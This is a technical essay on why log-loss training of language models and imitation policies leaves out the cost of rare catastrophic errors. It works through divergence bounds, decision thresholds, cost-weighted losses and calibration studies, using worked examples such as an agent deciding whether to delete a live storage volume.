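# Likelihood training and the unequal cost of errors: why rare catastrophes go unpriced and what can be done

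## What likelihood training measures and why the cost of an error is missing

Likelihood training fits a statistical model so that it gives recorded data the highest possible probability. It is the first and largest stage of training language models, which learn from text, and a common way to train driving systems and robot controllers, which learn from recordings of human operators. The people using it only have to supply examples. They don't have to specify what the system is for or which mistakes would be serious.

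A recorded example shows only what happened, not how much harm the alternatives would have done. Training can therefore penalize a misplaced comma exactly as much as a command that erases a company's customer records. This hardly matters for most purposes, because most mistakes do little harm. It matters for catastrophic errors, which are rare, do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary ones, and usually can't be undone. Paul Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines catastrophes more narrowly, as events that people would refuse to accept even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

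### Pretraining, post-training and imitation learning

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training process in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks, typically by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers or actions and the training procedure adjusts it according to the reward or penalty that follows. Developers also post-train on chosen examples of good answers, which is likelihood training, like pretraining, but on less data. After both stages, a model can serve as an agent that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands or change files.

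Imitation learning is the corresponding idea in robotics. A policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, learns to copy the recorded actions of a demonstrator, usually a person, performing a task. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the recorded action from the situation in which it was taken. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The same arithmetic therefore applies to a chatbot, a steering policy and a command-line agent.

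Likelihood training uses log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 nats. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, because the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

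### Why no cost appears in the formula

Write s for the context (the text so far, or the road ahead of the car) and a for the action. Let p(a | s) be the frequency with which the recorded people take that action in that context, and q(a | s) the probability that the model gives it. The average log loss of the model is

L(q) = −E[ log q(a | s) ],

where the average E runs over contexts and actions as they occur in the data. Since −log q equals −log p + log(p/q), the average splits into two parts:

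L(q) = −E[ log p(a | s) ] + E[ log( p(a | s) / q(a | s) ) ] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The term H(p) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the recorded people remain even to an observer who knows all their habits. The model does not affect it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities q instead of the data's probabilities p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q matches p in every context that occurs. Training can therefore lower the log loss only by bringing q closer to p. For the same reason, log loss is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model's probabilities are the true ones.

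Now take a cost function c(a, s), a rule that assigns to each action in each state of the world a number for how bad it is. (For simplicity, let s include everything about the state that bears on the cost.) If the system acts by drawing from its own probabilities, its expected cost is

C(q) = Σ p(s) Σ q(a | s) c(a, s),

with the sums running over contexts and actions. The function c appears in C and nowhere in L. Multiply the cost of one action by a thousand, and the log loss, its gradient and the trained model all stay exactly as they were.

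Another difference is that log loss averages over what the recorded people did, while expected cost averages over what the model does. If the model sometimes takes an action that the people never took, that action has its own term in the expected cost but not in the log loss.

### What "treats errors alike" means

Log loss penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. But the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome, so it is the same no matter which wrong action received the remaining probability.

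Suppose the recorded command deletes a folder of temporary files, and two models each give it a probability of 0.9. The first model puts the remaining 0.1 on a command that only lists the folder, and the second puts it on a command that wipes the disk. Both have a loss of 0.105 nats. *Tunable Sensitivity to Large Errors in Neural Network Training* (Keren, Sabato and Schuller, 2016) gives the gradient with respect to the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. It is q − 1 for the recorded option and q for every other option, where q is the probability the model gives that option. Training therefore pushes down the second model's score for wiping the disk with a gradient of 0.1, the same as for the first model's score for listing the folder.

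Log loss does not exactly track even the number of errors. In a toy problem by Keren and colleagues, a network can only place one threshold on a line, and even the best threshold misclassifies 2.5% of the examples. Under log loss, those examples pulled the threshold away from its best position, and the test error was 4.9%. An update rule less sensitive to large errors reduced it to 3.6%. If log loss can diverge from the error count in so simple a case, there is no reason to expect it to reflect how serious each error is.

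*Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016), a short note by jessicat on the AI Alignment Forum, observes that a system trained to imitate people will try to match every aspect of their behaviour, though we often care much more about some aspects than others. In next-token prediction, the difference in importance can be extreme. For example, the token that turns a dose of 10 mg into 100 mg and the full stop after it each contribute one term to the training loss.

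A model trained on likelihood can still learn which errors are severe. People avoid disastrous actions, so recordings contain few of them, and a good deal of text describes what happened after someone deleted the wrong database. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned something about consequences. But when a model cannot get everything right, log loss has no term that favours being right where mistakes do the most harm.

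### Two models with nearly the same loss

In this example, an agent issues one in 100,000 of its commands in a rare context, such as a session connected to a live customer database instead of a test copy, where a wrong command costs $1,000,000. Everywhere else, a wrong command costs $1. The recorded expert always gives the right command, and the agent samples each command from the probabilities it assigns.

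| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right command, ordinary contexts | 0.9901 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the right command, rare contexts | 0.5 | 0.999999 |
| Average log loss, in nats | 0.00996 | 0.01005 |
| Expected cost per command | about $5 | about $0.01 |

Model A has the lower log loss, but its errors cost about 500 times as much. Rare contexts add only 0.00001 × 0.69, or about 0.000007 nats, to its average loss. Its advantage of one ten-thousandth in ordinary contexts lowers that average by about 0.0001 nats, some fifteen times as much. But the expected cost per command is $5 for rare errors and about a cent for ordinary ones.

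Suppose Model A were far worse in rare contexts and gave the right command a probability of only 0.00004 there. It would fail in those contexts almost every time, and its overall expected cost would be about $10 per command. Its log loss would still roughly equal Model B's, so validation loss would be almost no help in choosing between them.

The numbers are invented, and a sensible operator would not let the agent draw commands at random; a threshold for asking a person could catch some of A's failures. But actual training runs also show that a model can make more errors and cost less. In *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, Ho and Wookey (2020) trained small networks to recognise a digit that they had made rare in a standard collection of handwritten numerals. They assigned invented prices of $2,000 to a missed case and $100 to a false alarm. Networks trained with ordinary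 log loss erred on 0.37% of the test images, at an average cost of $5.78 per image. Networks trained with the prices in the loss erred on 0.91% of images, more than twice as often, but their average cost was $2.81 per image.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model's average fit to the data can improve while its fit in the tail gets worse. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked two quantities, both based on the log-ratio between the data's probability for a response and the model's. The KL divergence is the mean of this log-ratio, and what they call the coverage profile is the share of responses for which it exceeds a chosen number. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was the better predictor of success for a system allowed many attempts at a problem. But it weights responses by their frequency and not by the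 cost of getting them wrong, so it would not fix model B's problem either.

### A lopsided penalty

Log loss heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to something that occurs in the data, but barely penalizes it for giving a small probability to something that doesn't. If an event occurs to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, the penalty is 6.9 nats. At one in a million it is 13.8 nats, and at zero it is infinite. But if the model gives 0.001 to a disastrous action that never occurs in the data and 0.999 to the recorded action, the penalty is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. If the disaster costs $1,000,000, that 0.001 probability adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every command. The penalty depends only on the probability given to the recorded action, so it would be the same if the 0.001 had gone to a harmless synonym.

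*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives a physical example of this. An expert steers around a tree, going left half of the time and right the other half. The policy can only represent a single bell curve of steering angles with a fixed width. Behaviour cloning fits that curve to cover both of the expert's choices, which puts its peak between them, at the tree. Ke and colleagues note that the divergence becomes infinite if the policy leaves out something the expert does, but contains no explicit penalty for doing things the expert never does.

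Swapping the two distributions gives KL(q‖p), which instead averages over the model's own actions and heavily penalises any action the expert would hardly ever take. In the example, the policy then settles on one side of the tree. This divergence is harder to compute because it requires the expert's probability for actions that the model chose. Recordings do not provide that probability directly, so Ke and colleagues estimate it or consult the expert during training.

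The reversed form is common in post-training, where the reference probabilities are available and it serves as a penalty for straying from the pretrained model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that this is attractive for safety because whatever is impossible under the base policy remains impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso consider a language model that behaves like the original 99% of the time and otherwise emits one particular string that the original would almost never produce. Its reversed divergence from the original is 13.35 nats. In the direction that log loss uses, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. Neither direction accounts for how harmful an error is. The reversed form penalises unusual actions, but an unusual action may be harmless and a familiar one ruinous.

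### What a small divergence guarantees

One might still hope that training can push the divergence low enough for the missing cost not to matter. There is a guarantee of this kind, and it takes two steps to derive. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If every cost lies within a range R, from the cheapest outcome to the most expensive, then moving from p to q can at worst shift that much probability from the cheapest outcome to the most expensive. The expected costs therefore differ by at most R times the total variation distance. The other step is Pinsker's inequality, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) lists among the standard relations: the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Together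 they give

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ R × √(KL/2),

where C(p) is the expected cost of the demonstrators themselves.

When R is 1, as with a quality score between 0 and 1, a divergence of one millionth of a nat keeps the model's expected score within 0.0007 of the demonstrators', which is an excellent guarantee. When R is $1,000,000, the same divergence guarantees only that the expected costs per command differ by at most $707. Reducing that to $1 would require a divergence of 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. For models A and B, the expert is perfectly predictable, so the entropy is zero and the log loss equals the divergence. The bound is then about $70,600 for A and $70,900 for B. Both bounds hold, but they are too loose to be useful and they rank the models in the wrong order.

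The bound is a worst case. If the demonstrators never take the disastrous action, the model's probability of taking it cannot exceed the divergence, which gives a tighter bound. A divergence of a millionth of a nat would then limit the expected damage to about $1 per command. But model A's divergence is around 0.01 nats, so even the tighter bound allows expected damage of about $10,000 per command.

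If costs have no upper limit, a small divergence no longer guarantees that average costs are close. Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for the reversed divergence. If the reference distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, another distribution can be arbitrarily close to it and still have an arbitrarily large average. Their construction raises the probability of outcomes above a level t to about c/t, which raises the average by about c, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the tail is light, a small divergence keeps the averages close. In the direction that log loss uses, the guarantee can fail even without a heavy tail. A model that gives a one-in-a-million chance to an action of unlimited cost adds about a millionth of a nat to the divergence, but the amount it adds to the expected cost has no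 limit.

Results for whole sequences of actions depend on range in the same way. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a theorem for the favourable case in which the model can represent the true policy. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the learned policy's shortfall from the expert shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded sequences and does not grow with their length. This strong result helps explain why imitation works as well as it does. With a cost range of $1,000,000, however, guaranteeing a shortfall below $1 would take more than two trillion recorded sequences. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an explanatory page on AI alignment, argues more generally that the usual settings of learning theory do not provide good enough bounds where a single mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe.

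### Three causes that are easy to confuse

The absence of error costs from the objective is only one possible explanation for a trained system's ruinous mistake. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training would reach q = p, and the missing costs would matter only through the demonstrators' own mistakes. Real models never reach q = p, and log loss distributes the remaining error without regard to its cost, as it did between A and B.

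Scarcity of examples is a separate problem, and would persist even if the objective included the right cost for each error. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that rarely comes up heads. If the number of recorded tosses is no more than about one divided by the chance of heads, the data may well contain no heads, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of that chance is then exactly zero. Similarly, a log of 100,000 commands has a 37% chance of missing a context that occurs once in 100,000 commands. Chen and colleagues can ignore such missing probability in their analysis of coverage because there is so little of it, but an analysis of cost has to include it because it may account for most of the expected damage.

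Rare cases that do appear in the data still carry little weight in the average loss. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that language models reduce their overall loss mainly by reducing the loss on frequent words. These words also dominate the usual benchmarks, so benchmark scores improve as the loss falls. A developer may therefore see both improve without learning anything about the rare cases.

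A system can also fail because its own actions lead it into situations that the data do not contain. Training and validation by log loss are open loop: they compare the model's outputs with a fixed recording, which those outputs cannot change. In deployment, the loop is closed, so the model's outputs affect its later inputs. If a car drifts slightly towards the verge, its next view of the road is from an angle that no careful driver recorded, and its errors may compound from there. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that once a program's outputs affect what it encounters next, deployment may lose all resemblance to training. They add that the existing theory of imitation covered only environments that restart, such as one in which a driving agent receives a new car after every crash. That assumption does not hold for catastrophic errors,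 which allow no restart.

Adding a term to the objective that penalizes errors according to their harm does not help in contexts with no training examples, and adding more recordings of ordinary work does not make the objective account for harm. Both changes may also miss the states that arise only from the model's own mistakes.

### The perfect imitator

If training succeeded completely, the system would act exactly as its demonstrators would in every situation, including repeating their rare disasters at the same rate. Suppose human operators issue a million commands a year and wipe a production database once in every million. A system that copies them exactly but issues a billion commands a year would wipe a thousand databases a year instead of one, at the same rate per command.

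Faithful copying also offers protection, because a perfect imitator avoids whatever its demonstrators reliably avoid. Cohen and colleagues designed a cautious imitator to provide this protection before the copy is perfect. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit, and that requests for help become steadily rarer. In a toy simulation of a travel agency whose clients leave if its recommendations clearly miss their tastes, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left.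 The proof assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, and the simulation used only about half a million simple candidates, a much simpler setting than a modern neural network.

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, and reject them all in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Their position is compatible with the arithmetic above, because an imitator could avoid things that people practically never do and still cause, at scale, the accidents that people cause once in a million attempts.

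### Five views on where the cost should enter

If the training measure leaves out the cost of errors, something else has to account for it. Researchers and engineers have argued for five ways to do this, which differ in how much of likelihood training they keep. Some can be combined.

- Add the cost at the decision. The model supplies honest probabilities, and a separate rule weighs them by cost before choosing an action or asking a person.
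- Write the cost into the training loss, so that expensive mistakes count for more while the model is learning.
- Replace the average with a tail objective such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst stated fraction of outcomes.
- Let the system learn from consequences. After imitation it acts, often in simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to what follows.
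- Handle catastrophes apart from ordinary learning, with tests that search for rare failures and limits that block them. *Learning with Catastrophes* belongs here: it proposes a judge that recognises catastrophic behaviour and an adversary that looks for situations that provoke it before the system meets them in the world.

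## The case for adding costs only when a decision is made

On the first view, training should leave out the cost of errors. A model should supply accurate probabilities, and whoever uses them should supply the costs. A weather forecaster, for example, doesn't raise the stated chance of rain because one listener has hay lying in a field. The farmer weighs the forecast against the cost of wet hay and decides whether to bring it in. Someone planning a picnic uses the same forecast and decides differently. If the price of hay doubles, the farmer's decision may change, but the forecast should stay the same.

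### Penalties that favour honest probabilities

The argument depends on log loss being a proper scoring rule, which means that a model scores best on average by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability q that the model gives to an event and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the event's true probability is p, the average score is (p − q)² plus a term that doesn't depend on q, so the best choice is q = p.

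Not every sensible-looking penalty has this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between q and the outcome, its average is p + q(1 − 2p), and for any event less likely than not the best report is zero. A model trained this way would learn to report a 0.3% chance of disaster as no chance at all. (Objectives that count only the worst outcomes also lose properness, which matters for a later section.)

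A calibrated model's probabilities match observed frequencies, so it rains on a tenth of the days on which the model gives a 10% chance of rain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect log loss to push models towards a weak form of calibration. If the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability have too high a total probability, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor and renormalising would lower the log loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will therefore have made it by the end of training. But this ensures only that the total is right, and the model can still make large errors in rare contexts.

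A forecast can also be calibrated without being informative. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help to the farmer. Proper scoring rules reward a model both for calibration and for distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

### From probabilities to actions

Let y stand for whatever the system cannot observe but the cost depends on, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Given the model's probabilities q(y), the expected cost of an action a is

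Σ q(y) c(a, y),

summed over the possibilities for y. The rule is to take the action for which this sum is smallest. If the probabilities are right, no other rule has a lower expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the rule can require acting as if something were true when it is probably false. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

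With two possible actions, the rule reduces to a threshold. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, and that the model gives pneumonia a probability q. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q) × 1, and staying silent has an expected cost of q × 99. The alarm is the cheaper choice when 1 − q is at most 99q, so when q is at least 1%. In general, the threshold is

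cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

If correct decisions also have costs, each cost in the formula is the cost of the error minus the cost of the correct decision in the same situation.

This rule would help Model A from the previous section, which was right only half of the time in sessions connected to a live database. Suppose asking a person costs $5. In a live session, the model's best command has an expected cost of $500,000, so it asks. In other sessions the expected cost is about a cent, so it proceeds. The average cost falls from about $5 per command to about a cent without any retraining. However, this works only if the model can recognise a live session and its probability of 0.5 reflects its real chance of being right.

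### One predictor, many costs

Keeping costs out of training is convenient because the same model can then be used for decisions with different costs. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment it approves and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A single weight on fraud cases, fixed during training, could suit only one of these thresholds.

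Costs are also easy to get wrong. Elkan describes a standard dataset of German loan applicants whose published cost table charged 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether the customer is good or bad, so the two entries should be equal. The table counted the lost profit on good customers as a cost, which measured that entry against a different baseline from the rest. An operator who applies costs at the decision can fix such a mistake by correcting the table, but one who put the costs in the training loss has to retrain the model. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and computing decisions from the resulting probabilities.

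Semantic segmentation of street scenes is a larger example. A network labels every pixel of an image as road, person, building and so on, normally by choosing the most probable class. In *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) show that this default is itself a cost rule that treats every confusion as equally bad. They took a trained network and changed only the rule for choosing a class, using two invented cost tables. The "altruistic" table assigned overlooking a person a cost up to a thousand times that of the least serious mistakes. The "egoistic" table protected only the car's passengers.

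In the part of the image showing the street ahead, the default rule found 94.98% of the pixels that belonged to people. The altruistic rule found 99.81%, which cut the share missed from about 5% to 0.2%, and the egoistic rule found 70.07%. But only 41.12% of the pixels that the altruistic rule labelled "person" were correct, compared with 89.87% under the default rule, so a car that acted on those labels might brake for many people who weren't there. Chan and colleagues establish that designers choose costs even when they never think about them, but they did not test any driving, and they leave open how such labels would affect route planning.

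### When weights in the loss make predictions worse

These are arguments from convenience, and someone who knows the costs in advance and expects them to stay fixed could reply that the model should be trained on them. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested that reply in *Misaligned by Design* by comparing two ways of handling a class that counts 99 times as much as any other. Weighted training gives the loss on each example of that class 99 times the weight of the rest. The alternative trains the network on ordinary log loss and then adjusts its predictions with a formula.

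If a network's probability for class y is q(y) and the weight on that class is w(y), the prediction that minimises the weighted log loss is

q_w(y) = w(y) q(y) / Σ w(k) q(k),

with the sum running over all classes k. Weighted log loss is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule, because the best prediction under it is deliberately inflated. With two classes and a weight of 99, a 1% chance of pneumonia becomes a prediction of 50%. Choosing the larger prediction then amounts to using the 1% threshold. Both methods aim at the same final predictions, and differ only in what the network trains on.

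Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays, using deep neural networks, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, using vision transformers. They scaled the weights so that a network that had learned only the class frequencies would start with the same loss under both methods, and they trained each version five times. The table gives average results on test images. Weighted loss is the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimise, so lower is better. Classification utility scores the final decisions with the same weights, and higher is better.

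| Class given extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
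| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting predictions after ordinary training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every row. Its worst run beat the best run of weighted training in every row except infiltration. The resulting decisions differed less. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, but was equal to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration. Weighted training beat ordinary training without adjustment, so the costs still have to be included, either during training or afterwards.

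Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a loss determines both which prediction the network should make given what it has learned and how much it gains by learning more. Heavy weights lead to the right prediction but reduce the gain from learning more. For example, suppose a group of patients each appear to have a 30% chance of pneumonia, and closer study of the images would split the group into halves with chances of 10% and 50%. Under ordinary log loss, learning this lowers the average loss by 0.102 nats. With 99-to-1 weights scaled to the same total, the optimal predictions for 10%, 30% and 50% are all close to 1 (0.917, 0.977 and 0.990), so the same discovery lowers the average loss by only 0.008 nats, about a thirteenth as much.

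This is arguably appropriate, because a doctor with 99-to-1 costs treats the patient at 10% and at 50% alike. Near the 1% threshold, where a distinction can change the decision, the weighted loss gives a slightly larger reward for making it: splitting a group at 1% into halves at 0.1% and 1.9% is worth 0.0057 nats with the weights and 0.0050 without. But a network learns gradually by following the slope of the loss, so it learns little where the loss is nearly flat. Learning the easy distinctions may also help it learn the harder ones near the threshold. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate it, and Autor and colleagues allow that weights might help where the early learning is very easy.

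The study covers classification with a cost ratio of 99. It does not cover a ratio of a million, sequences of decisions, or conditions that change after training, and the last two matter for agents. It still undercuts the assumption that a known cost always belongs in the loss. Anyone who proposes a weighted loss should now compare it with ordinary training, with costs added only when a decision is made.

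### What a language model's probabilities refer to

The X-ray network gives the probability that the patient is ill, which determines the cost, whereas a language model gives probabilities for the next token. An agent about to clean up a storage volume might give the delete command a probability of 0.95 because engineers nearly always delete volumes like this one. That can be a perfectly calibrated prediction of what an engineer would type, but it is not the probability that the volume holds live data, which the model may not output at all.

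Language models also usually generate text without considering expected cost, either by sampling each token from their probabilities or by taking the most probable one. Sampling reproduces the habits of the people whose writing is in the data. Taking the most probable token treats all mistakes as equally costly, as the default rule in segmentation does. To account for costs when a decision is made, a developer has to add a step that obtains a probability of harm and compares it with a threshold.

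The simplest way to get that probability is to ask the model for it, but post-training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that training on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of the probabilities that Llama-70B assigned to its answers. Asking models to state their confidence in words or numbers helped, especially if they first listed several possible answers. These are old models tested on ordinary questions, where a probability of 70% instead of 80% is a noticeable error, whereas much smaller errors can matter when the outcome is a rare catastrophe.

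### An agent that is 0.3% sure

Suppose the agent estimates a 0.3% chance that the volume is live. Deleting a live volume would cost $1,000,000, and asking the owner costs $5. Deletion has an expected cost of 0.003 × $1,000,000 = $3,000, so the agent should ask. Asking is cheaper whenever the chance that the volume is live is above 5/1,000,000, or 0.0005%.

This decision is very safe, because the agent's estimate could be 600 times too high and asking would still be no worse than deleting. The difficulty comes when the agent reports a probability below the threshold and deletes without asking. Suppose it reports a one-in-a-million chance that each volume in a group is live, when one in 10,000 actually is. Each deletion then has an expected cost of $100, while asking would have cost $5. An error of a hundredth of a percentage point would not show up on most measures of calibration.

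Proper scoring rules differ greatly in how heavily they penalise such errors. If the true chance is 0.3% and the model reports one in a million, its average Brier score is worse by only nine millionths, while its average log loss is worse by 0.021 nats. Both scores are best on average when the model reports the true chance, but the Brier score improves very little when a model gets small probabilities right.

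*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the Brier score in a way that shows how one predictor can serve users with different error costs. Suppose each user wants an answer only if the model's confidence q is at least some threshold t. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and no answer scores zero. If the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is q − q²/2 when the answer is correct and −q²/2 when it is wrong. Apart from a constant factor, this is a reward for being correct minus the Brier score. A model trained on it therefore serves all these users at once, but only five in a million of them have a threshold at least as strict as that of the owner of the storage volume.

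### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Another approach is to tell the language model the penalty for a mistake and let it decide whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes this for benchmarks, most of which reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of q − (1 − q) t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q is above t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. Ideally, the penalty would reflect real harm, but harm varies with the application and the user, so the paper recommends only that benchmarks state some penalty explicitly.

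In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with 4,326 short factual questions on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. Having each model answer twice, and abstain if the answers disagreed, improved the scores.

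An earlier attempt to train a model to follow stated thresholds, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced a model that behaved almost identically whatever threshold it was given. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure largely to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the answers are right and half are wrong, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size, and the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9.

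He and colleagues removed the division, but then a few questions with strict thresholds could dominate training, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. To prevent this, they scaled down all the rewards for strict thresholds by a common factor, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and introduced the scaling gradually. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

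That is real control over caution, though 81% is short of the 90% requested. A larger model missed its targets by an average of 0.1 percentage points when all test questions were pooled, but by about 37 points on a set of hard factual questions. The model was never trained on thresholds above 0.9 or tested above 0.95. For the storage volume, the threshold would be 0.999995 and the penalty 199,999.

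He and colleagues also examined a rival model trained to report its confidence as a number. All of its reports were multiples of 0.1, although its instructions didn't require this. Such a model can report a 0% or 10% chance of live data but nothing in between, so it would either delete the volume without asking or ask about every volume, whatever the threshold.

### Setting a risk budget for a frozen model

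An operator who doesn't trust a model's probabilities can treat them as scores and find a safe threshold by experiment. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied this for fast models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, for example to block harmful prompts or discard irrelevant documents. No person reviews doubtful cases, so the system blocks doubtful prompts and keeps doubtful documents. The operator sets a budget, such as "at most 5% of the prompts we let through may be harmful", and wants to let through as many prompts as the budget allows.

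If the scores were calibrated, letting through everything that scored below 5% would keep the risk within a 5% budget. Messoudi and Mansar tested this rule with eight general and specialised models, plus a document ranker, on six datasets and with budgets from 5% to 50%. It exceeded the budget in 42% of the cases where they could measure the risk. The average calibration error of one model, Jev, ranged from 0.034 on one dataset to 0.29 on another. Choosing the threshold that looked best on a labelled sample exceeded the budget more often, in 51.7% of cases, but usually by less.

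A third method, Learn Then Test, exceeded the budget in only 7.8% of cases. It tries candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and runs a statistical test on each, using labelled examples that played no part in building the model or choosing the candidates. It accepts a threshold only if the sample contains so few errors that this would be unlikely if the true risk were above the budget, and it stops at the first failure. If it accepts none, the system blocks everything. At a budget of 5%, the method found an acceptable threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. Better predictions help. After one small model was fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, the method found an acceptable threshold for it in 31 of 36 settings, up from 13.

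The number of labelled examples needed grows quickly as the budget shrinks. Even if the sample contains no errors, certifying a budget α with 90% confidence takes at least log(0.1)/log(1 − α) examples among those the system would let through. A budget of 5% requires 45. The storage volume's threshold of five in a million requires about 460,000 volumes that the agent would have deleted without asking, all checked and found not to be live. They would also have to come from the same conditions in which the agent will work, since the guarantee no longer holds if those conditions change.

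## The case for writing costs into the training loss

A decision threshold can trigger a request for help when a model is uncertain, but it can't reduce the uncertainty. Accurate predictions in contexts where errors are most harmful have to come from training, which is the main argument for putting costs into the loss. A model has limited capacity and data, so it will make errors somewhere. Under log loss, where it makes them depends largely on how often each context occurs. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to points from a curve. The line must miss some of the points, and changing their weights changes which ones it misses.

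Weights would also correct the loss's ranking of Models A and B from the first section, so that it matches the order of their expected costs. Suppose the developer multiplies the loss in live database sessions by 1,000,000, the ratio between the two costs. Model A's average loss rises from about 0.01 to 6.94 nats, while Model B's stays at about 0.01.

Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way*, add that the loss shapes a network's inner layers as well as its output. Training with costs might therefore produce features that separate the cases that are harmful to confuse. Weighted training gave worse predictions in the X-ray experiments of Autor and colleagues, which is evidence against this, though the experiments covered only weights on whole classes.

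### Class weights, cost matrices and focal loss

Let y be the recorded answer and q(k) the probability that the model gives to answer k. The simplest change to log loss is a class weight:

−w(y) log q(y).

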